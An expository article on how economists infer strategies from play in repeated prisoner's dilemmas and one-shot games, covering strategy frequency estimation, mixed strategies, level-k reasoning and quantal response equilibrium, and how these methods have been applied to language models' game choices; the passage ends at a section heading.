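Economists write strategies as *finite automata*. An automaton has a few internal states, each of which prescribes a move, and both players' latest moves determine the next state. Dvorak's example is tit-for-tat, which starts in a state that prescribes cooperation and has a second state that prescribes defection. After each round, it goes to the cooperating state if the other player cooperated and to the defecting state otherwise. Grim trigger has the same two states, but any defection sends it to the defecting state for good. Always defect needs only one state. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its move after either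 of the two higher payoffs and switches otherwise, so it cooperates after both players made the same move and defects after they made different ones.

Strategies that depend only on the previous round can also be written as a list of five moves. In the table, CD means the player cooperated and the other defected, and DC means the reverse. The Forgiver strategy punishes only in the round right after the other player exploits it.

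| Strategy | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C |
| Forgiver | C | C | D | C | C |

The last four strategies have the same entries in the first three columns, and between them they cover all four possible combinations in the last two. So an observer can tell them apart only by what a player does after it has defected.

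The row for grim trigger is exact only for a player that makes no errors. Suppose a player is in the defecting state but cooperates by mistake, and the other player cooperates too. The automaton prescribes defection in the next round, while the row prescribes cooperation. The table can't represent strategies that count rounds, such as a trigger strategy that punishes a defection for two rounds and then returns to cooperation.

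### Estimating how common each strategy is

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) estimated how many of their human subjects used each of six strategies: the first five in the table and the two-round trigger. Their method, strategy frequency estimation, is a finite mixture model in which the candidate rules are automata.

1. Choose the candidate strategies and write each one as an automaton.
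2. Run every automaton through every player's record. Start it afresh at the beginning of each game, feed it the moves that both players actually made, and note what it prescribes in each round.
3. For player $i$ and strategy $k$, count the rounds $m_{ik}$, out of $n_i$, in which the player made the prescribed move. With a constant error rate $\gamma$, the likelihood of the record is $(1-\gamma)^{m_{ik}}\gamma^{\,n_i-m_{ik}}$.
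4. Find the shares $\pi_k$ and the error rate $\gamma$ that maximise

$$\sum_i \ln \sum_k \pi_k\,(1-\gamma)^{m_{ik}}\,\gamma^{\,n_i-m_{ik}}$$

Suppose that the other player's moves in a six-round game are C C D C C C and the model's are C C C D C C. With an error rate of 0.1, the candidates compare like this:

| Strategy | Prescribed moves | Matches | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C C C D C C | 6 | 0.53 |
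| Always cooperate | C C C C C C | 5 | 0.059 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C C C D D C | 5 | 0.059 |
| Two-round trigger | C C C D D C | 5 | 0.059 |
| Grim trigger | C C C D D D | 4 | 0.0066 |
| Always defect | D D D D D D | 1 | 0.000009 |

If the six strategies are equally common, the probability that this model uses tit-for-tat is 74 per cent. All the evidence distinguishing tit-for-tat from the other cooperative strategies comes from rounds 4 to 6, after the other player's single defection.

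Dal Bó and Fréchette used six versions of the game, combining three rewards for mutual cooperation with continuation probabilities of one half and three quarters. They estimated the strategy shares and the error rate separately for each version. For the version with the lowest reward and a continuation probability of one half, Dvorak's replication gives an error rate of 6 per cent, so a tit-for-tat player cooperates with probability 0.94 in the cooperative state and 0.06 in the defecting state.

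### When nobody defects

In Dvorak's example of error-free players who either always cooperate or use grim trigger, nobody defects, so every record has a likelihood of 1 under both strategies. Each player then contributes $\ln(\pi_{\text{cooperate}}+\pi_{\text{grim}})$ to the total in step 4. This term depends only on the sum of the two shares, so 90 and 10 per cent fit exactly as well as 10 and 90. Adding tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift or the two-round trigger to the candidates allows even more combinations of shares to fit equally well, because those strategies also prescribe cooperation until someone defects.

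Real data can come close to this. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2 and estimated the strategies of both sides. Some participants could not chat with the model, some could chat before each game, and some before every round. The table shows the estimates for GPT-5.2, along with the share of rounds that came after a defection in the same game.

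| | No chat | Chat before each game | Chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds that follow a defection | 46.5% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.2: tit-for-tat | 90.3% | 47.3% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.2: grim trigger | 7.5% | 42.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2: always cooperate | 0.0% | 5.0% | 23.3% |

GPT-5.2's estimated strategies are less forgiving when there is chat before the game, but Anwar and Georgalos attribute the differences to the histories the model encountered. In every condition, it cooperated in the first round of at least about 90% of games, and when cooperation broke down, the human had usually defected first. With chat, fewer than one in six rounds could help distinguish between the cooperative strategies.

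Even a round that follows a defection may not distinguish two strategies. If the other player defects and never cooperates again, tit-for-tat and grim trigger both prescribe defection for the rest of the game. Their choices differ only if the other player returns to cooperation. In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data in a Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, people who studied histories that fitted several strategies tended to infer one that punishes.

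### Producing the missing histories

The most direct remedy is an opponent that the researcher has programmed to defect at chosen moments. Two short games are enough to separate all six strategies in the first table. In both, the opponent cooperates twice and then defects in round 3. In round 4 it cooperates in one game and defects in the other. A player that always cooperates never reacts, and one that always defects gives itself away in round 1. The other four all defect in round 4, and their moves in round 5 tell them apart:

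| Strategy | Round 5, if the opponent returned to cooperation | Round 5, if the opponent defected again |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C | D |
| Grim trigger | D | D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | D | C |
| Forgiver | C | C |

Noise can also produce the missing histories. If two players with cooperative strategies each make errors in 5 per cent of their moves, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one of them will defect before the last round of a five-round game, leaving a later round to show the reaction. If the error rate is 1 per cent, the chance is only 8 per cent. Experimenters can add noise deliberately. In an experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, whose design Anwar and Georgalos adapted, each player saw a signal of the other's move that was correct nine times out of ten. But this may change the strategies that the experimenter wants to measure, because a player who knows that some apparent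 defections are accidents has a reason to forgive them.

Longer games make it easier to identify strategies that count rounds, provided a player defects. Grim trigger and the two-round trigger prescribe the same moves for two rounds after a defection, so their moves can't differ before round 4, even if a player defects in round 1. Only one game in eight lasts that long when the continuation probability is one half, compared with 42 per cent when it is three quarters.

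With the *strategy method*, the researcher asks what the player would do after each possible history instead of waiting for that history to occur. The number of questions grows quickly with how far back the strategy looks. Counting the first round of the game, there are five situations to ask about if it looks back one round, 21 if it looks back two and 85 if it looks back three.

### Pure or mixed strategies

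The strategies so far are *pure*, so they prescribe a definite move in each situation and any departure is an error. Economists disagree about whether people use pure strategies or randomise. In Breitmoser's *semi-grim* strategy, a player cooperates with probability about 0.9 after mutual cooperation, 0.3 after exactly one player defected, and 0.1 after mutual defection.

The set of candidate strategies has a large effect on which strategies subjects appear to follow. *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Romero and Rosokha, 2023) describes two analyses of the same data from one version of Dal Bó and Fréchette's game. One used pure strategies as candidates and estimated that 55 per cent of subjects played tit-for-tat. The other, by Breitmoser, allowed mixed strategies and estimated that 90 per cent played semi-grim.

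Romero and Rosokha then ran an experiment in which they knew the true strategies. Each of 124 people set a probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four outcomes, and a computer played 20 games on their behalf. Two thirds of the strategies involved some randomising, but none was semi-grim. Many of the mixed ones resembled tit-for-tat with noise, with more cooperation after the player had defected and the opponent had cooperated (DC) than after the reverse (CD). Yet when Romero and Rosokha fitted Breitmoser's candidate strategies to the moves, they estimated semi-grim's share at 35 per cent.

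Two features of semi-grim explain the error. It leaves the first move open, so it can fit players who open with cooperation and players who open with defection. It also has an adjustable probability of cooperating in the two situations where only one player defected, each of which followed only about one round in ten. Otherwise, it almost always cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects after mutual defection, much as tit-for-tat and grim trigger do. The analysis therefore classified some people with almost pure strategies as semi-grim, including one who almost always defected. Using pure candidates also distorted the results, since the estimate for tit-for-tat included people who played a noisy version of it, but the overall results were closer to the truth.

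Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, defend semi-grim with about 145,000 decisions from 12 experiments. A model that mixes people who nearly always defect with two semi-grim types fitted these data better than any combination of pure strategies they tried. The two semi-grim types differ only in how often they cooperate in the first round. Backhaus and Breitmoser also object to Romero and Rosokha's method because someone who commits to one strategy for 20 games spreads the risk over all of them and may choose differently from someone who decides one move at a time.

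Average behaviour can't settle the dispute. Suppose that 30 per cent of players use tit-for-tat, 30 per cent open with cooperation and then repeat their own last move, and 40 per cent use grim trigger. If all of them reach each situation equally often, the average rate of cooperation is 100 per cent after CC, 30 per cent after CD, 30 per cent after DC and zero after DD. These rates are close to those of semi-grim, although no player randomises.

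Repeated observations of the same person are more informative. Backhaus and Breitmoser studied people who had been exploited at least five times, a situation in which tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift all prescribe defection. Between 69 and 76 per cent of them made choices statistically compatible with tossing a coin. The test is weak for people with only five observations, because four defections and one cooperative move are enough to pass. Even so, a tit-for-tat player with a 10 per cent error rate would pass only 41 per cent of the time with five observations. Many people must therefore randomise, switch strategies between games or use a strategy outside the usual list. The evidence that they use semi-grim in particular is weaker, because the method has detected semi-grim in data where nobody used it.

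A researcher studying a language model can avoid much of this dispute by presenting the same history many times and measuring the probability of each move directly.

### First applications to language models

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) applied strategy frequency estimation to Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old. Each model played 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Such opponents switch between cooperation and defection, so they produce histories that cooperative partners don't. Fontana and colleagues scored how closely each model's play resembled each strategy. The scores need not add up to 1, so they are not shares of a population.

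Llama 3's play was closest to grim trigger against every opponent. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 resembled grim trigger against hostile opponents, but resembled an always-cooperate strategy against opponents that cooperated more than about 60 per cent of the time.

The label can change without the strategy changing. A model that cooperates whenever the other player cooperated in at least seven of the last ten rounds would mostly defect against hostile opponents and mostly cooperate with friendly ones. No such rule was among the candidates, so the method would have given this model two different labels. The grim trigger label can also fit a player that always defects. Against an opponent that cooperates 40 per cent of the time, a grim-trigger player cooperates for fewer than two rounds on average before it starts to defect, so over 100 rounds the two are almost indistinguishable.

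### Asking for a move after every outcome

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) used the strategy method. They asked each model for its move in the first round and its move after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, which the prompt described. They collected 50 answers from each model in each of these five cases. The prompt called the moves L and R, never mentioned the prisoner's dilemma, and asked for one letter without an explanation. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector earned 5 and a lone cooperator 0.

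| Cooperative answers out of 50 | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Strategy they inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay lose-shift with randomness |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

The fifth model, GPT-5, cooperated in 27 of 50 answers after DC. This places it about halfway between win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver, which differ only in what they do after DC.

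These answers show differences that would not appear in ordinary games between the models, because all five nearly always cooperated from the first round onward. But the frequencies are more reliable than the strategy names. Gemini's strategy differs from both win-stay lose-shift and grim trigger mainly after mutual defection, where win-stay lose-shift would give 50 cooperative answers and grim trigger would give none. Gemini gave 21, which is slightly closer to grim trigger. GPT-4o cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects after the other three outcomes, but its answers don't show whether it would punish forever, because the prompt describes only one round.

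Pal and colleagues then varied how much a player gains by defecting, from nothing up to the whole value of mutual cooperation. Claude kept to Forgiver until the gain reached its maximum. As the gain grew, GPT-5 moved from Forgiver to a strategy close to always defect, and GPT-4o moved from win-stay lose-shift to grim trigger.

They also told the models that the game would end after each round with a stated probability, between 1 and 50 per cent. Claude gave the same answers throughout, which leaves it open to exploitation. Forgiver alternates between cooperation and defection against a player that always defects, so that player earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. In an endless game this averages 3 points, the same as mutual cooperation. But the 5 comes first, so if the game can end, always defecting pays more. When the game continues with probability $\delta$, the average per round is

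$$\frac{5+\delta}{1+\delta}$$

which exceeds 3 whenever $\delta$ is below 1, and is 3.67 when the game ends half the time.

Llama changed from generous tit-for-tat to grim trigger when the prompt included a stopping probability, whatever its value, so it seems to have responded to the mention of a probability rather than its size.

Single sentences about the model's aim had larger effects. "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five models always or almost always defect, and "Be a saint" made four of them always cooperate. After "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o nearly always defected, although the original prompt already said that their reward was their total points. The strategies in the table therefore don't show how the models would play if told to earn as much as possible.

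### Changing the size of the payoffs

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the best strategy unchanged for a player that cares only about its expected payoff. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also leaves models' behaviour unchanged. Five models each played against copies of themselves in 10,000 games of ten rounds. The payoffs were penalties to minimise: 2 each if both players cooperated, 6 each if both defected, and, if only one defected, 0 for the defector and 10 for the cooperator. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. They wrote the prompts in five languages and told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish.

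| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Records matching exactly one rule, factors of 0.1 or less | Records matching exactly one rule, factors of 0.25 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | 10% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | 32% | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | 72% | 54% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | 45% | 17% |

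Every model's cooperation rate changed by more than chance would explain, but not in the same direction. Grok went from mostly defecting when the numbers were tiny to mostly cooperating when they were larger, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative. Most of the change came at the low end of the scale.

The prediction of no change assumes that errors don't depend on the stakes. Logit errors do, but they can't easily explain Grok's choices. If Grok made logit errors, its cooperation rate should have started near one half and moved in one direction from there. Instead, it crossed from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating. Han and colleagues suggest other explanations, including the way models represent numbers below 1, but their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

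They also compared each player's ten moves with four rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. Averaged over all the conditions, fewer than a quarter of the players' records matched exactly one rule. The others matched several rules or none. For example, a player that cooperates for ten rounds with a cooperative partner matches every rule except always defect. Grok probably had records of both kinds. As the payoffs grew, the share of its records that matched exactly one rule fell, but its play also came closer to the nearest rule, from 0.92 departures per game at the smallest factor to 0.37 at the largest.

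When no rule matched, a neural network trained on simulated players chose the label. It correctly identified the rule 98.5 per cent of the time on new simulated players like those in its training data. But it had to choose one of the four rules even for records that none of them had produced. No candidate rule matched the play in 94.6 per cent of all records labelled tit-for-tat and 97.1 per cent of those labelled win-stay lose-shift. Han and colleagues therefore treat the labels as showing only which rule the play resembled. A rise in the share of "tit-for-tat" in their data is almost no evidence that any model copied the other player's last move.

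A description without labels is more useful here. Let $p_{CD}$ be the probability of cooperating after CD, and so on for the other outcomes. Han and colleagues define two averages:

$$\text{reciprocity} = \frac{(p_{CC}+p_{DC})-(p_{CD}+p_{DD})}{2} \qquad \text{persistence} = \frac{(p_{CC}+p_{CD})-(p_{DC}+p_{DD})}{2}$$

Reciprocity measures how much a player's move depends on the other player's last move, and persistence measures how much it depends on the player's own last move. Tit-for-tat has a reciprocity of 1 and a persistence of 0. Persistence was higher than reciprocity in all five models, and Qwen's reciprocity was negative.

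This might mean that the models tend to repeat their own moves, but pooling different games can produce the same result. If a model always cooperates in half of its games and always defects in the other half, persistence in the pooled data is 1, even though the model never responds to its own last move. Han and colleagues note that Qwen and Grok often played unconditionally, either cooperating or defecting throughout, and the estimates combine games with cooperative and selfish instructions. Calculating persistence separately for each instruction would remove part of this effect.

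### Described histories and live play

Pal and colleagues asked models about hypothetical game histories, while Han and colleagues observed models playing games. Inferring a strategy from hypothetical histories assumes that a model would make the same move if it reached that point in a real game.

Evidence from people is mixed on whether writing down a strategy changes how they play. In *Strategy choice in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Dal Bó and Frechette (2013) found that asking people to design strategies had a negligible effect on their behaviour. In Romero and Rosokha's experiment, after being exploited, people cooperated 35 per cent of the time in live play but only 12 per cent of the time in their final written strategies. Romero and Rosokha suggest that commitment to a strategy for many games, time for deliberation and learning during the experiment could all have contributed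 to the difference.

Some of these reasons don't apply to a language model, which reads its history as text whether the game is live or described. If the live and described prompts contain exactly the same words, the probabilities are the same. However, live prompts usually contain more, such as all the earlier rounds and sometimes the model's own reasoning about them.

Pal and colleagues found that Claude's choice can depend on rounds before the last one. Claude always cooperated after mutual cooperation when the prompt described only the last round, but when the prompt described the last two, Claude defected after mutual cooperation if the other player had exploited it in the round before. The Forgiver strategy in the table therefore doesn't predict Claude's moves when Claude can see even two rounds.

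Their live games can't test the other answers. All five models played ten rounds against each other and against copies of themselves, with the full history in the prompt. No model defected before the last round, so the games never reached the situations in which the inferred strategies differ. The first move allows a weak comparison. Gemini opened with cooperation in 41 of 50 answers to the described game and in all 12 live games. If its true rate in live games were also 82 per cent, it would open all 12 with cooperation about 9 per cent of the time.

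OpenAI's models may show a larger difference between answers to described histories and live play. GPT-5's answers to described histories fell between win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver, which both prescribe cooperation after mutual defection. In live games without chat against people, GPT-5.2 played closest to tit-for-tat, which prescribes defection there. But the model version, the payoffs and the prompt also differed, so the contrast may not be due to live play at all.

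A direct comparison would use one model and one programmed opponent that defects at chosen moments. The researcher would save each live transcript and sample the model's next move from it many times. She would then describe the same history in new conversations, either in full or with only the last round, and sample the next move again. If the full description gives the same probabilities as the live transcript but the short one doesn't, the model is using earlier rounds, and the strategy method needs longer histories. If the full description also gives different probabilities, the model responds differently to moves it made itself, and its answers to described histories can't replace live play.

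## Inferring depth of reasoning and randomisation in one-shot games

In a game played only once, players have no history to respond to, so each must work out what the others will probably do. A researcher may want to know how far a player carries that reasoning, or whether it randomises on purpose, but its choices in a single game are often consistent with several answers.

### Levels in a guessing game

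Suppose each member of a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the group's average wins. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others, and economists usually assume that such players average 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0, so it guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects level-1 opponents and guesses 22.2. In general, a level-$k$ player guesses

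$$50 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k$$

In equilibrium everyone guesses 0.

Level 2 is not the only rule that leads to a guess of 22. Two thirds of the average can never exceed 66.7, so a player might rule out all guesses above that, expect the other players' guesses to be spread evenly over the remaining range, and guess two thirds of 33.3, or about 22. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, call this type D1, for one round of eliminating dominated guesses, and point out that its guess matches level 2's in every game of this form. A player who had read that people's first guesses average about 37 would guess 24 or 25, which could be mistaken for level 2 with a small error. A guess of 27 could come from either level 1 or level 2 with a larger error.

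The level assigned to a player also depends on the guess assumed for level 0. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes play this game, and the largest guessed 44.44 at every temperature. That guess falls between levels 0 and 1 if level 0 is assumed to guess 50, but it is exactly level 2 if level 0 is assumed to guess 100, because two thirds of two thirds of 100 is 44.44.

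### Sixteen games instead of one

Costa-Gomes and Crawford removed much of this ambiguity by having each of 88 people play 16 two-person guessing games, with no feedback between games. Each player had their own limits and target, and earned more the closer their guess came to their target times their partner's guess.

Players could guess outside their limits, but any such guess counted as the nearest limit.

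In one game, the player had limits of 300 and 900 and a target of 0.7, while the partner had limits of 100 and 900 and a target of 1.3. A level-1 player expects the partner to guess 500 on average, so she guesses 0.7 × 500 = 350. A level-2 player expects the partner to reason like a level-1 player. The partner would then expect her to guess 600 on average, the midpoint of her range, and would guess 1.3 × 600 = 780, so she guesses 0.7 × 780 = 546. The table adds two more games.

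| Type | Game described above | Partner's target 1.5, player's upper limit 500 | A game with both targets above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 350 | 350 | 500 |
| Level 2 | 546 | 420 | 500 |
| Level 3 | 318.5 | 367.5 | 500 |
| D1 | 451.5 | 420 | 500 |
| Equilibrium | 300 | 500 | 500 |

The last game separates none of the types, and the middle one can't separate level 2 from D1. Level 2 and D1 make different guesses in 13 of the 16 games.

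Of the 88 subjects, 43 made exactly the guess that a single type prescribes in at least seven games. Twenty of them matched level 1, twelve level 2, three level 3 and eight equilibrium. Each game had between 200 and 800 whole-number guesses within a player's limits, so matches this frequent are very unlikely to be accidental. They also make it unlikely that these subjects were following an unlisted rule that only resembled the one they matched.

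The other 45 were harder to classify. Costa-Gomes and Crawford fitted a model in which a subject makes their type's exact guess with some probability and otherwise makes logit errors. This model assigned 43 of the 88 subjects to level 1. They then checked for missing types by treating each subject's own 16 guesses as an extra candidate type. If another subject's guesses explain a person's choices better than the assigned type does, the two may share a rule that isn't on the list. After this test, 27 subjects remained at level 1, and 30 of the 88 had no reliable classification. A researcher with answers from many language models could use each model's answers as an extra candidate type in the same way.

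### One action for each level

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, state the condition that a single game must meet. Let $a^{(0)}$ be the level-0 action and $a^{(k)}$ the best reply to $a^{(k-1)}$. The game distinguishes all levels up to $K$ if

$$a^{(j)} \neq a^{(k)} \quad \text{whenever } 0 \le j < k \le K$$

Some games that researchers have used to measure depth of reasoning can't distinguish level 2 from level 0. Suppose two players each claim items from a pool and get nothing if their claims overlap. If level 0 claims some of the items, level 1 claims the rest, and level 2 claims the same items as level 0. In any game with a finite number of actions, the sequence of choices eventually repeats, which limits the depth the game can measure.

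Zhang and Sarkar built one new game and adapted three others:

| Game | Actions from level 0 upwards | Distinct up to |
|---|---|---|
| Ring game | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 | Level 9 |
| Modified 11–20 game | 70, 68, 66, … 50 | Level 10 |
| All-pay auction | 0, 1, 2, … 10 | Level 10 |
| Nash demand game | 20, 19, 18, … 11, then 9 | Level 10 |

In the ring game, five players sit in a circle and each picks a number from 1 to 20. A player earns that number of points, plus a bonus of 10 if it is exactly 3 below the left neighbour's number and a bonus of 3 if it is exactly 7 above the right neighbour's. Players at levels 1, 2 and 3 pick 17, 14 and 11. A level-4 player expects both neighbours to pick 11, and so picks 18, which would earn 21 points, instead of 8, which would earn 18.

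This jump makes the ring game the most informative of the four. In the other three, a model could work out the first step and repeat it without reasoning about what each opponent believes. In the ring game, repeating the first step gives 8 at level 4, which doesn't match the choice at any level.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro. In one condition, the prompt described an opponent reasoning at a level from 0 to 9, and the correct answer was the action one level higher. In the ring game, DeepSeek and Qwen chose the correct action in about 86 per cent of trials, Gemma in 71 per cent and Sonnet in 41 per cent. Sonnet's choice was within one level of the correct one in 98 per cent of trials. All four models mostly got the individual best replies right, and Sonnet erred by stopping one step too early.

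Sonnet fell short only beyond depth 4, where the prompts also changed. The prompts described the simpler opponents in words ("a basic strategic thinker") but named the level of the others, so Sonnet may have played the named level instead of responding to it. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of depth.

These scores show how deeply a model can reason when it knows its opponent's level. Costa-Gomes and Crawford similarly found that, after training, a large majority of people could work out any type's guesses, including the equilibrium guesses that few subjects made unprompted. To find a model's default level, a researcher would have to leave the opponent undescribed.

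### When the expected opponent makes errors

In a second condition, the models saw 30 of the opponent's earlier moves, which included logit errors, and had to infer its level. At the lowest error setting, they gave the scored answer in 80 to 91 per cent of trials in the modified 11–20 game, 55 to 66 per cent in the ring game, 10 to 18 per cent in the all-pay auction and below 3 per cent in the Nash demand game. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that models are much worse at inferring depth from past play.

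However, the scoring counts only the best reply to the opponent's error-free move as correct, and this is often not the best reply to the moves shown to the models. In the auction, both players pay their bids and the higher bidder wins 12. A level-1 opponent bids 1 if it makes no errors. At this setting it bids 1 about 67 per cent of the time, 2 about 22 per cent, and more than 2 the other 11 per cent. Bidding 3 against this opponent earns 8.1 on average and bidding 2 earns 7.4, but the scoring counts only 2 as correct.

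For opponents at levels 1 to 8, the same calculation always puts the best reply one bid above the scored answer, so a model that replied perfectly would usually be wrong by exactly one level. In the auction, the models' answers were within one level of the scored answer in 78 to 90 per cent of trials. In the Nash demand game, the best reply to a level-1 opponent's record is about 15 and the scored answer is 18, so even allowing an error of one level wouldn't help. Good replies to an error-prone opponent would produce the low scores in these two games, so the scores are weak evidence of shallow reasoning.

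A researcher can infer a player's level of reasoning from an action only if they know what the player expected. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, describe two people who always defect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One expects opponents to choose strategies at random, which is a level-1 belief, and the other expects them to always defect, which is a level-2 belief. Gill and Rosokha therefore asked their subjects for beliefs as well as strategies.

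### Models as players with one fixed level

Teo proposes that a language model retrieves a level from training according to the kind of game, and then keeps to it. In the guessing game, larger Qwen models mostly guessed lower, as they would if they reasoned more deeply, but two of the six sizes broke the pattern. The largest model guessed 44.44. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9 when Teo stored its weights at four-bit precision and 44.5 at eight-bit. The formula above would put the four-bit version at level 10 and the eight-bit version below level 1, but a change in rounding is unlikely to add that many steps of reasoning.

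Teo also had the models play ten rounds of a public goods game, in which each of four players divides 20 tokens between themselves and a shared pot. People's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens a round, while contributions from models of every size stayed flat or rose. The largest model almost never cut its contribution in the last round, even when told in the prompt which round was last.

This is good evidence that the models' behaviour was static, but not that they reasoned at a particular level. A token in the pot returns only 0.4 to the player who gives it, so a selfish player at any level from 1 upwards gives nothing. Gill and Rosokha make the same point about single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, where every player above level 0 defects. The models' steady contributions must come from something else, such as a cooperative habit. A fixed level also doesn't describe the newer models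 in Zhang and Sarkar's experiment, whose depth of reasoning increased with that of the opponent described to them.

### Errors that can fit anything

Level-$k$ explains departures from equilibrium by mistaken beliefs about other players, whereas *quantal response equilibrium* explains them by random errors in how each player values its own options. Each player has correct beliefs about how often the others choose each of their options, and an option's value is its expected payoff given those probabilities. The errors are usually logit, with $\lambda$ again measuring how sharply choices respond to differences in value.

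Level-$k$ and quantal response models overlap. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a close variant of level-$k$, players respond to a mixture of lower levels. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer's *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* relates this model to a quantal response model whose players underestimate how sharply others respond to payoffs.

Quantal response equilibrium fits experimental data well, which impressed economists. But Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that without restrictions on the errors, it can fit any behaviour in any single game, as long as players choose every option at least occasionally.

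*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) shows by example that valuation errors averaging zero can produce any choice frequency. In the example, option 1 is worth 1 and option 2 is worth 2. The player values option 2 correctly, but overvalues option 1 by 2 with probability 0.9 and undervalues it by 18 otherwise. The errors average zero, yet the player chooses the worse option 90 per cent of the time. Changing the probability, and adjusting the 18 to keep the average at zero, can produce any other frequency. Giving both options the same error distribution doesn't prevent this if the errors can be correlated.

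In a game, the researcher can calculate every option's expected payoff from the observed choice frequencies, then construct errors like these for each player. The observed behaviour is then a quantal response equilibrium, and more observations of the same game would never contradict this.

One remedy is to restrict the errors. With logit errors and a single value of $\lambda$, a player's choice probabilities in a three-option game must lie on particular curves, which rules out most behaviour. In a symmetric game with two options, the same restriction may rule out very little. Goeree and colleagues propose weaker conditions. One is that players choose options with higher expected payoffs more often, which a researcher can check within a single game.

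Haile and colleagues prefer to compare choices across games. If the error distribution stays the same and a change in the game raises the expected payoff of just one option, the player can't choose that option less often. If the researcher instead removes an option without changing the expected payoffs of the others, the player must choose each remaining option at least as often as before. These comparisons are no longer effective tests if the researcher estimates a new $\lambda$ for every version of the game, as many studies had done. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2019) later introduced a formal test that doesn't assume a particular error distribution.

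### A prize that should make no difference

Foster's matching pennies experiment compares versions of a game in this way. The row player wants to match and the column player wants to mismatch. With a base prize of 100 dollars, the payoffs to Row and Column are:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 100$m$, 100 | 100, 200 |
| Row plays Bottom | 100, 200 | 200, 100 |

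Foster set the multiplier $m$ to 2, 4 or 8. In equilibrium, Row must make Column indifferent, and Column's payoffs don't contain $m$, so Row plays Top half the time whatever the prize. Column must make Row indifferent, so Column plays Left with probability $1/m$. Raising Row's prize should therefore change only Column's behaviour.

All six models responded to their own prize instead. These are their choices at the 100-dollar base prize when they reasoned before answering:

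| | Top, $m$ = 4 | Top, $m$ = 8 | Left, $m$ = 4 | Left, $m$ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.6% | 99.6% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.8% | 99.6% | 19.2% | 17.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 95.6% | 96.7% | 47.7% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 93% | 19% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96% | 98% | 38% | 32% |

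People do much the same. In the original human experiment, 96 per cent chose Top when the multiplier was 8.

Quantal response equilibrium allows players to respond somewhat to their own prize, but it doesn't allow all of these choices if each model's opponent is a copy of itself. At a multiplier of 4, Qwen almost never plays Left as Column, so Top earns Row about 105 dollars on average and Bottom about 199. Qwen still chose Top nearly every time. Gemma and Gemini also chose Top more often than Bottom when Bottom would have earned more against their own play as Column. These choices violate the condition that players choose better options more often. However, the prompt mentioned only "another participant", so the models may have expected an opponent unlike themselves.

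Level-$k$ fits Qwen's choices better. A level-1 Row treats Left and Right as equally likely and picks Top. A level-1 Column is indifferent between Left and Right, so a level-2 Row also picks Top. A level-2 Column expects Top and picks Right. Qwen's choices in both roles fit level 2, but its choices as Row fit level 1 equally well.

### Choosing a probability and carrying it out

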